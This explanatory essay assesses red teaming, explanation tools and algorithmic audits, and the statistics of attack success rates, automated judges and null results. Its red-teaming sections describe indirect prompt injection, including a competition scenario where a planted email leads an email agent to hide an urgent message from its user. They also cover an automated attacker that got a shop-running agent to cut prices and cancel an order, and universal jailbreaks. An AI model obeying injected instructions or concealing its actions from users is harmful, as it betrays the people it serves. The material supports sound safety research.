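# Red teaming, explanation engines and algorithmic assessments: what they can establish about AI safety and accountability

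## What are red teaming, explanation engines and algorithmic assessments?

Red teaming, explanation engines and algorithmic assessments are three ways of checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system and the organisation behind it. In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries or difficult users to search for a system's failures. An explanation engine is software that produces an account of why a model gave a particular output. An algorithmic assessment is a structured examination of a system and its effects against stated criteria. Companies use all three before and after releasing a product, and some laws now require an assessment. The practices apply to decision systems, which score or sort people for loans and jobs, and to general-purpose language models, the software behind chatbots.

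"Explanation engine" is not a settled term. Researchers mostly say "explainability tools" or "interpretability tools", and call the field explainable AI (XAI). "Algorithmic assessment" is an umbrella term whose most common forms are the algorithm audit and the algorithmic impact assessment, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020).

### One lender, three checks

A lender might use two AI systems. One is a credit-scoring model that scores each application from the applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the lender declines anyone who scores below a cut-off. The other is a chatbot on the lender's website that answers customers' questions using a language model rented from another company.

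A red team attacks both the chatbot and the scoring model. Its members write to the chatbot as a confused pensioner, an angry customer or a fraudster, and try to make it disclose somebody else's balance, invent an interest rate or give advice on overstating income. They submit slightly altered applications to the scoring model, looking for a change that raises the score without making the borrower less risky, such as splitting one large debt into several small ones. A judge, which may be a person, a written rule or another model, then decides which outputs count as failures. An invented interest rate can have legal consequences. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, point to Air Canada, which was held legally responsible in 2024 for an incorrect claim by its customer-support chatbot.

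The lender uses the explanation engine when an applicant asks why it turned her down. One common method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the scoring model's outputs on applications close to hers. Another, SHAP, calculates how much each input shifts the score on average, across all combinations of the other inputs. The result might be that debts lowered the score by 35 points, a short credit history lowered it by 20, and income raised it by 10. This explanation is post-hoc, meaning it is computed after the fact for a model that wasn't built to be readable. The lender wouldn't need one if it used a model simple enough to read directly, such as a table of points. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, considers that the standards for justifying credit decisions largely dictate such transparent systems. The chatbot's answers are harder to explain. A customer can ask it for its reasons, but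 the reply is also generated text and may have little to do with what produced the earlier answer.

For the assessment, somebody compares outcomes between groups in last year's decisions. Suppose the lender approved 60 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.70. *Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a survey of the field for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights organisation, describes a widely used yardstick from employment testing, under which a ratio below 0.80 calls for a closer look, as the lender's does. A fuller assessment would also cover what data the model was trained on, who can overturn a refusal and whether anyone tested the chatbot before launch.

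The parties to an assessment can disagree about which criterion to use. The lending company Upstart agreed to have a monitor examine its fair-lending record, but according to Bogen, the two reached an impasse over how to treat statistical uncertainty when testing whether an equally accurate model with less disparate impact existed.

### Where the practices come from

Red teaming began in war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues trace the colour to US exercises during the Cold War, where red stood for the Soviet Union. By 2003, when the Defense Science Board published *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, the Pentagon's advisers used the term for surrogate enemies, devil's advocates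 and outside advisory boards. The Board thought organisations set up all of these to challenge their own plans. Its chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams mixed at best, and most of the failures the Board listed were organisational, such as the bureaucracy capturing the team or the team being too far removed from the decisions. One of the long-lived successes was a Navy programme that had looked for weaknesses in missile submarines since the early 1970s. It answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who had the power to order corrections.

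Computer security took up the method in the 1960s, when several users began to share one machine and could in principle read each other's files. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recount how a panel under the consultant James Anderson told the US Air Force in October 1972 that "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried to get round the controls of existing systems. The panel thought patching the holes would be difficult, expensive and probably futile. The Defense Intelligence Agency tested one of its systems extensively in-house, then let teams from other intelligence bodies attack it between July 1971 and August 1972. The test was a disaster for the agency, according to Multicians, a website on the history of the Multics operating system. Security researchers came to call the routine of attacking systems and fixing the flaws "penetrate and patch".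 *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* describes it as mostly unending, because more flaws kept appearing and some fixes introduced new ones.

Red teaming has only recently been extended to AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that it would be generally beneficial, but the practice became widely known only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked leading language models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. That October, President Biden included red teaming in an executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

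Explanation engines descend from the expert systems of the 1970s. MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, followed hand-written rules, so it could explain a diagnosis by listing the rules it had actually used. Neural networks learn their behaviour from data and have no such rules to list, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained networks. Demand for explanations grew in the 2010s with public concern about racial bias in software for criminal sentencing and credit. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded an explainable AI (XAI) programme that aimed to produce models people could understand without a great loss of performance. Much of the work that followed was post-hoc, explaining outputs after the fact, which raised a problem MYCIN did not have with faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually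 produced the output.

Algorithmic assessments draw on two earlier practices, one from social science and one from environmental law. The first is the audit study, which researchers designed to detect discrimination. Two testers who are alike except in ethnicity, for example, approach the same landlord, and after many such visits the researchers compare how landlords treated each group. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, credits Christian Sandvig and colleagues with adapting the design to algorithms in 2014, with real or simulated users in place of the testers. The second is the environmental impact assessment. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to describe the expected environmental effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before going ahead. Algorithmic impact assessments apply this approach to software. The two kinds of assessment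 still differ in timing. An audit study measures existing conduct, while an impact assessment is a forecast, usually by the people who want the project.

### Safety, transparency and accountability

Safety, transparency and accountability can each exist without the others, though promoters of these tools often mention them together. A system is safe if its use causes no more harm than people should accept. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and context of use. It distinguishes this from explainability, which means making those processes understandable to people. A lender could be transparent in this sense by publishing every weight of its scoring model, even if no applicant understood the model and it still treated women unfairly.

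Accountability is a relation in which an organisation must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Kun calls this body a forum and writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Kun illustrates the relation with Magna Carta of 1215, under which the barons of England were to elect twenty-five of their number. Any four of these could bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, backed by the threat of force.

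A technical result therefore cannot provide accountability by itself. Suppose the lender's red team gets the chatbot to disclose a stranger's balance and reports it to the head of product, who postpones the repair because the launch is next week. The finding is sound, but no one outside the company knows of it, and no one inside who objects can overrule the decision. The declined applicant is in a similar position if she learns that her debts lowered her score but has nobody to appeal to. In Kun's scheme, both cases supply information but lack discussion, judgment and sanction.

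Bogen describes the 2022 settlement of a US discrimination case over Meta's housing advertisements. It set metrics that the company's ad-delivery system had to meet, required a third-party reviewer to check Meta's reports against them, and let the parties return to court if they disagreed. The measurements were as technical as those in any bias audit, and the court could impose consequences. Sanctions need not be legal. Kun also counts audits by outside groups that publicise the results, which put the developer's reputation at stake.

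Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf similarly concluded in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (2023), written after the DEF CON event, that red teaming supports accountability only where laws and enforcement are in place. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, is more pessimistic. It warns that audits may entrench the industry's power while putting the burden of accountability on those with the fewest resources. This objection to relying on audits in place of structural remedies would hold even if every audit were accurate.

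### Four kinds of claim

People use these checks to support at least four different claims, and evidence that settles one may be nearly useless for another.

The easiest claim to establish is that a failure exists. A single transcript is enough to show that a chatbot can disclose another customer's balance, provided that others accept the judge's verdict on it. The tiger teams of the 1970s produced this kind of evidence for the Air Force. It disproved any claim that the systems were secure, but it could not show how many security holes remained.

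"Fewer than one conversation in ten thousand discloses a balance" is a claim that failures are rarer than some rate. Supporting it requires the number of trials and a definition of the conversations it covers. Red teamers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, so their attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, is not the failure rate ordinary customers will meet. It could be far higher than that rate, or lower if real attackers are more inventive. A null result, in which testers observed no failure, is also evidence for this kind of claim, and its weight depends on how many attempts they made and of what kind.

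An explanation engine is meant to show what caused a decision. If a lender declined an applicant because of her debts and not her postcode, changing her debts would have changed the outcome, but changing her postcode would not. Outcome statistics do not establish whether this is true. Bogen notes that a system can pass statistical tests for bias and still reach its conclusions through unacceptable stereotypes. An explanation can establish the cause only if it is faithful, which somebody has to test separately.

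The final claim is that an organisation met its obligations, for example that the lender compared outcomes for men and women before launch or kept the technical records a law requires. The evidence is documents, dates and interviews. This evidence doesn't establish whether the model is harmful, because a lender can meet every such obligation with a harmful model or have no paperwork for a harmless one.

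Much confusion comes from mistaking one of these claims for another. Gillespie and colleagues observe that companies often announce that red teamers tested a new product before its release. Taken literally, this is a claim about conduct, that the company ran a test, but the public is likely to hear a claim about rates, that failures are now rare.

### Access and assessors

An assessor's type of access to a model affects what they can find, above all about causes. With black-box access, an assessor sees only inputs and outputs, like a member of the public typing into the lender's chatbot. White-box access also covers the model's weights and internal activity. The lender may well have white-box access to its own scoring model but only black-box access to the language model it rents for its chatbot, in which case it could not inspect the inside of that language model.

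Assessors also differ in whom they answer to. Internal assessors work for the organisation whose system they examine. They know the system best and can act before launch, but their employer sets their budget and decides what they may disclose. Contracted assessors are hired from outside the organisation. They usually have access to internal documents and staff, but they may hope for more work from the same client. Third-party assessors, typically journalists and academics, are outside both the developer and the organisation using the system. They are freest to publish but often have access only to the public version of a product. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree, which seems right, since who chooses the questions and who controls publication matter more than the label.

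### Loose terms

The terms for these exercises have no fixed meanings. Bogen found "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" used interchangeably, and argues that the first thing to ask about any exercise is its goal. Red teaming can mean searching for harms that nobody foresaw, which calls for a broad mix of testers who are free to explore, or testing whether a particular safeguard works, which calls for specialists and a fixed protocol. "Audit" can mean a voluntary demonstration that a company follows a set of requirements, or the collection of evidence for a lawsuit. A stricter definition limits audits to assessments against a standard by someone who reports to people other than the system's builders, which excludes red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier security writers who insisted that red teaming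 "is not an audit", because people who think they are being audited share less about their weaknesses.

There is no agreement on how to clarify the term "red teaming". *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) presents AI red teaming as a branch of cybersecurity red teaming and recommends that it adopt the older field's methods. Majumdar and colleagues also want to learn from cybersecurity, but they would widen the term again, to mean a critical exercise that starts by asking whether a project needs AI at all. Singh and colleagues report that the closing remarks at DEF CON in 2023 included a discussion of whether the event should have used the name "red-teaming".

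Official definitions have not helped much. Biden's order described AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. Feffer and colleagues object that this does not specify who should take part, with what resources, or what should happen to the findings. A lender could meet such a definition by having two of its own engineers test a system for an afternoon. Bogen makes more demanding recommendations, that assessors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined, and that they set the threshold for concern before beginning any narrowly defined test.

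## How is a red-team exercise run, and what does its success rate measure?

Most red-team exercises on generative AI follow the same four steps, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues). Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to make it misbehave, and analyse the results in order to fix the system and test later ones. The study, by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. The choices made at each step change what an exercise finds and also change its attack success rate, which has become the usual way to summarise the results. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported this rate.

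### From threat model to retest

An exercise starts with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and alter. A lender with a chatbot might worry about a fraudster who types into the chat window, or about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Testers need only the public chatbot to play the fraudster, but to test indirect prompt injection they need control of a document the model will read.

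The threat model also determines which successes count. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* an automated attacker that OpenAI built to test its own models. They let it alter only one search result or similar item, or a few ordinary files, and discarded any attack that went further. A real attacker may control a web page but is unlikely to control the search tool that fetches it.

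The scope of an exercise covers which harms to look for, which version of the system to test and how much time is available. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Organisers must also decide whether to test the model alone or the whole product, with its filters and permissions. Wallace and colleagues ran some trials without those defences, and they warn that this makes attacks look more successful than they would be in use.

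The organisers then choose testers and write their instructions. In the examples that Feffer and colleagues collected, some organisers only asked testers to "make the AI behave badly", while others named one risk and listed its subcategories. Organisers often tell human testers what is off limits. They usually assign AI attackers a role, and often tell them that ethical constraints do not apply to them.

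In manual probing, a tester writes a message, reads the reply and adapts. In automated probing, software does this, often using another language model, and can try thousands of variations. Google DeepMind introduced a version of this in February 2022, using one language model to write test cases for another. Automated methods made up 190 of the 228 entries in Feffer's review. An exercise can also combine the two approaches, with people designing the scenarios and a program carrying out the attacks, or the reverse.

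A person or a program must then judge the outputs. For the lender, a simple program could check whether a reply contains another customer's account number. It is harder to decide whether a reply amounts to advice on overstating income, so the lender would need a person or a language model to read it.

The last steps are to report the failures, repair them and test again. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that organisations track each issue, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused new problems. A developer might retrain the model, add a filter or remove a permission, such as the chatbot's access to account balances. The retest is informative only if it includes attacks that the developer did not use to make the repair. When OpenAI trained its model GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's attacks, Wallace and colleagues used the weaker half of one set of attacks for training and kept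 the stronger half for testing. They also reserved whole categories of task for testing, including agentic coding, in which the model works on software by itself. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each reserved set, and 89 per cent in the set where it did best. Such detail on repairs is unusual.

### Experts, crowds and machines

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs one of the best-known expert teams. Its leader, Xander Davies, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that when a model should never answer a question, "We try really hard to get the answers out." The team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. It passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The institute's *Frontier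 AI Trends Report* adds that biosecurity exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

A red team often measures its results in time. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports how long the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, although the testers could still bypass every system. Hours of expert work are a sensible measure of the effort an attack takes, but they depend on the experts. If the team became more skilled between the two tests, the safeguards improved by more than the figure suggests, and a team with different methods might have got through in minutes both times.

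Expert teams also work outside security. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, describes a large medical exercise by Chang and colleagues in which 20.1 per cent of ChatGPT's responses contained inappropriate content. About half of these responses involved hallucinations, meaning invented information. Like other red-team figures, this is not the rate ordinary patients would encounter.

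Public exercises replace the small team with a crowd. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition run by the company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. Participants attacked AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending email or editing code, in 41 scenarios. In one, an agent sorts a user's email, and the attacker controls the text of a single marketing message. The attacker tries to make the agent mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

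In 32 of the scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored how well the agent's final reply hid this from the user. Participants did not know which of 13 models they were attacking. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. The report also describes a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they find in agents as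 companies deploy them.

OpenAI's GPT-Red is an advanced example of automated red teaming, trained by self-play. The attacker earned a reward for causing a valid failure, while a group of defending models earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As each side improved, it gave the other harder practice. The training used about as much computing power as the equivalent stage for OpenAI's main models.

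To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, removed the human-written attacks and had AI models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human participants when limited to one attack that it couldn't test first. GPT-Red, which could test and refine its attacks on the defending model, did substantially better than the humans. It also attacked a real vending-machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

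Contests between human and automated red teams do not establish that machines are now better overall. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why such contests are hard to score. Participants in open competitions range from experts to beginners, so the average human result understates what a good attacker can do. Automated systems also make far more attempts, at a very different cost per attempt. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

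In the retest of GPT-5.6, GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios fell below 4 per cent, but the model had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. None of the human attacks from the 2025 competition succeeded against it. This evidence is more independent, though people had written those attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

### How the set-up changes the findings

Who takes part affects both the attacks and the judging. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had attended regional universities in South Korea, where employers and others often look down on such graduates. The participants used their experience of discrimination to try to draw out a chatbot's prejudice against people like themselves. Doing so caused some stress and worsened how they felt about their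 own group. Because the study included no outsiders, it cannot show how much they would have missed. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Different judges would therefore have produced a different success rate from the same transcripts.

Red teams rarely seem to seek such variety. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners, none of whom had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Even in a large competition, the findings can depend on a few people. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes of wording. Four of the five each came from a single participant. If any one of those four people had not taken part, the competition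 might have missed a weakness that several companies' models shared.

Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions. They took five instruction texts from real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. An attacking model then produced 100 attacks from each version and used them against five target models, making 22,500 attacks in all. The attacker, the method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

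The success rate was 21.7 per cent when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. It was 15.1 per cent when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7 per cent when they left it undefined. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model, at about 1.31. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only about 5 per cent when they asked for something more specific, apparently because the explicit requests triggered refusals. A red team told to look for one serious danger could therefore rate a model as safer than a team with a vaguer brief would.

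The results for harm and level of detail are the firmest, because the researchers varied these directly. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so some other feature of those texts may explain the difference. The attackers were language models, which are known to be sensitive to wording, and human attackers might be less sensitive to it. Still, the same patterns appeared when the researchers used a stronger model, first as attacker and then as target.

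The number of attempts also affects how many successful attacks a team finds. In the Gray Swan competition, successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off, so a team that stopped after 1,000 attempts would have found about a tenth as many as one that made 10,000. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools as influences on the outcome, and notes that researchers have questioned whether red teaming gives reproducible results.

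### What the attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, and it depends on how attempts are counted. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could try an attack privately before submitting it for judgment, and they submitted 67,634 of their roughly 272,000 attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of the attempts but 12.8 per cent of the submissions. Counting by scenario also gives a different rate. Only 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted, or 35 per cent. The scenario rate is more useful to a company worried about a persistent attacker with one particular goal.

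In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a given threat model. Nobody observes this probability directly. They argue that comparing two rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately measures its own probability (measurement validity). They illustrate coherence with a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. Adding patients would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be worthless.

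An attack's success rate in red teaming also depends on how many attempts are allowed. Suppose an attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 63 per cent. Two researchers could therefore correctly report success rates of 1 per cent and 63 per cent for the same attack on the same model, if one measured success per attempt and the other measured success within 100 attempts.

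Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of this kind in a published paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their attack succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests, against 31 per cent for a rival method called GCG. But Huang and colleagues' method generated 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, whereas GCG got only one. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

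Huang's method varied a model's decoding settings, which control how randomly it picks each next word. To find out whether the successes came from the settings or from repeated sampling, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the test on two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model. They used the same 100 harmful requests and 49 settings, and sampled 49 replies to every request at every setting. The success rate per reply stayed near 20 per cent at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the settings became more random.

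This result occurs because very different patterns can produce the same average success rate. If each of 100 requests works 1 per cent of the time, about 63 of them will work at least once in 100 tries each. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1 per cent, but only one request will ever work. More random settings moved Llama 2 towards the first pattern by giving a small chance of success to many requests that had almost none, so more of them worked when tried repeatedly.

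This makes some sophisticated attacks look less impressive. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks with around 50 tries each, and the best reached 88 per cent success on a Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the plain requests, without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a highly random setting. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply succeeded. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Even so, anyone who presents a new attack that relies on many tries should show that it works better than repeating the plain request. Wallace and colleagues avoid part of this problem by plotting GPT-Red's success against the number of attempts, which lets readers compare models at the same number of attempts.

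A success rate can be invalid before any judge sees a reply if the test requests are not harmful. The 160 requests in the study by Chu and colleagues included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80 per cent in that category and presented them as a safety failure.

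### When the judge makes mistakes

Judges make two kinds of error. They miss real failures, and they flag harmless outputs. If a judge catches a share *t* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless outputs, then a system with a true failure rate *p* will on average have a reported rate of

*t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless outputs, which sounds respectable. It examines two chatbots, one that truly fails in 5 per cent of conversations and one that fails in 2 per cent:

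- For the worse chatbot, the reported rate is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 9.3 per cent.
- For the better one, it is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.7 per cent.

Both measured rates are too high, and even a chatbot that never failed would score 5 per cent. The worse chatbot fails two and a half times as often as the other, but it appears to fail only about 1.4 times as often. For both chatbots, most of the flagged conversations are harmless, because harmless conversations are so common that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the real failures that are flagged.

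If the judge's error rates are known, anyone can calculate the true rate by subtracting *f* from the reported rate and dividing the result by *t* − *f*. But the error rates may differ from one system to the next. Suppose the better chatbot has a chatty way of refusing, and the judge wrongly flags 8 per cent of its harmless replies but only 5 per cent of the other's. Its reported rate rises to 9.6 per cent, which makes it look like the worse of the two. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case. Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a safe way of responding that two automated judges often misclassified as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

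Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They attacked two Llama models with GCG and gave the same 1,040 replies to eight automated judges. The reported success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand and found little difference between the models, at 4.2 per cent for Llama 2 and 5.0 per cent for Llama 3. Most of the automated judges also gave the models similar rates. But OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama 3 more than twice the rate of Llama 2, while a classifier from the benchmark HarmBench gave it less than half, although the HarmBench gap could be chance. The moderation tool had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, and the classifier had missed many fake news stories and fake reviews.

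Some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. One of the eight judges checked only for phrases of refusal, so it counted any reply without one as a success, including an obvious joke. Others assessed whether the text could do damage. Of the 76 papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harmfulness, 23 gave none, and most of the rest took one from earlier work or left it to the judge. The success rate also depends on the cut-off. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting a score of 3 or more as success gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, and counting only a 5 gave 1.3 per cent.

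*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a harsher assessment, comparing automated judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from four models under several kinds of attack. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell to 45 per cent on one model's outputs. However, the sample was hard because the researchers labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

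The results of these two studies are more consistent than their headline numbers suggest. All eight of Wan's judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly all of which were failed attacks. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that the human labeller had counted as successes. Judges are reliable on most replies, which are easy to classify, but not on the few that determine the success rate. When successful attacks are rare, a judge can therefore be very accurate overall and still estimate that rate poorly.

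The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of outputs judged. If a judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, the probability that it will flag at least one of 100 harmless outputs is above 99 per cent. When an attack makes thousands of tries and stops at the first flagged reply, that reply may therefore be harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a case in which an attack based on mass sampling had the highest success rate of those compared, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. The obvious safeguard is to have people label a sample of outputs from each system and each attack. Using several automated judges is a weaker safeguard, because the same study found examples where nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong.

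### Reassurance or fault-finding?

Critics say the term "red teaming" is so loose that a company can do almost anything under that name and use it to reassure the public. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the exercise becomes merely performative without a process for acting on the findings. They also object that most AI red teams attack a finished model and ignore the decisions that led to it. Singh and colleagues found the same complaint among people who had done red teaming in other fields. One cybersecurity practitioner saw his task as persuading organisations to assess their risks rather than attacking their models.

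Singh and colleagues extend the criticism to public exercises, which let people test systems that companies have already built but give them no say in systems still under development. They ask whether the public is being protected or used as a resource. They see educational value in the events, because participants learn how these models fail, but they want the public involved much earlier, in ways that draw on people's everyday experience of harm from AI.

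Defenders can answer that red teaming is good at finding specific flaws and was never meant to certify that a system is safe. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise success rates but exempt exercises that aim only to find examples of bad behaviour. They describe these as a type of "existence proof", valuable for revealing problems that nobody had thought to look for. OpenAI did not need a success rate to learn that an outsider could change the vending machine's prices. *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that red teams can adapt to the system they are testing, unlike a fixed set of test questions.

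This defence seems right about the flaws that red teams find, and several of the criticisms are compatible with it. But it does not justify publishing a low success rate as evidence that a product is safe, or safer than a rival's. That uses the exercise as a measurement, so both of Chouldechova's conditions apply. Feffer and colleagues call a success rate uninterpretable without the instructions behind it. Readers also need to know how many tries each goal received and how often the judge was wrong about each system, which published rates often leave out.

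## If a red team finds nothing, how safe is the system?

One reproduced failure proves that a system has a flaw, whereas a null result can only put a limit on how often it fails.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the strength of the evidence from a confirmed failure and from a null result. If the procedure for confirming failures gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, Kaur calculates that a confirmed failure is 100 times as likely when the model is capable of the failure as when it isn't. When the failure is rare, a null result is almost equally likely in both cases, so it provides very little evidence either way.

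### The rule of three

Suppose the team sends the chatbot *n* prompts, and each has the same probability *p* of producing a failure, whatever happened with the others. The chance that every reply is clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* ≈ 3 and the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces its formal statement to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

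AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses them all could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which lowers that limit to 0.14 per cent.

The bound means that if the true rate were above 0.57 per cent, fewer than one in twenty such tests would find nothing. It does not mean that the rate is 95 per cent likely to be below 0.57 per cent, because that probability also depends on what was known about the model beforehand. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, which could be zero.

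Small failure rates matter because so many people use these systems. If a chatbot fails once in 10,000 queries, a test of 520 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing, yet over 10 million queries it will fail about 1,000 times. A lender might tolerate that many clumsy replies, but not that many disclosures of customers' balances. The red team would need to run about 30,000 prompts without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in 10,000.

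### How far a clean result should shift belief

A regulator may want to know how much more confident to be after a clean test. Kaur answers this by comparing two hypotheses, that the model fails at some worrying rate *p*, or that it fails half as often. Kaur chose a half because safety reports most commonly claim a 50 per cent reduction. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean test under the worrying hypothesis, divided by the chance of one under the safer hypothesis:

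likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds before the test that the model is the worrying one by this ratio gives the odds after it. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1 per cent, the ratio is about 0.07, so someone who began with even odds should now think there is a 7 per cent chance that the model is the worrying one. At a worrying rate of 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should lower their estimate only from 50 to 44 per cent.

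The formula can also be turned round to give the number of prompts a test needs:

| What a clean result should do to the odds | Worrying rate 1% | Worrying rate 0.1% | Worrying rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cut them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
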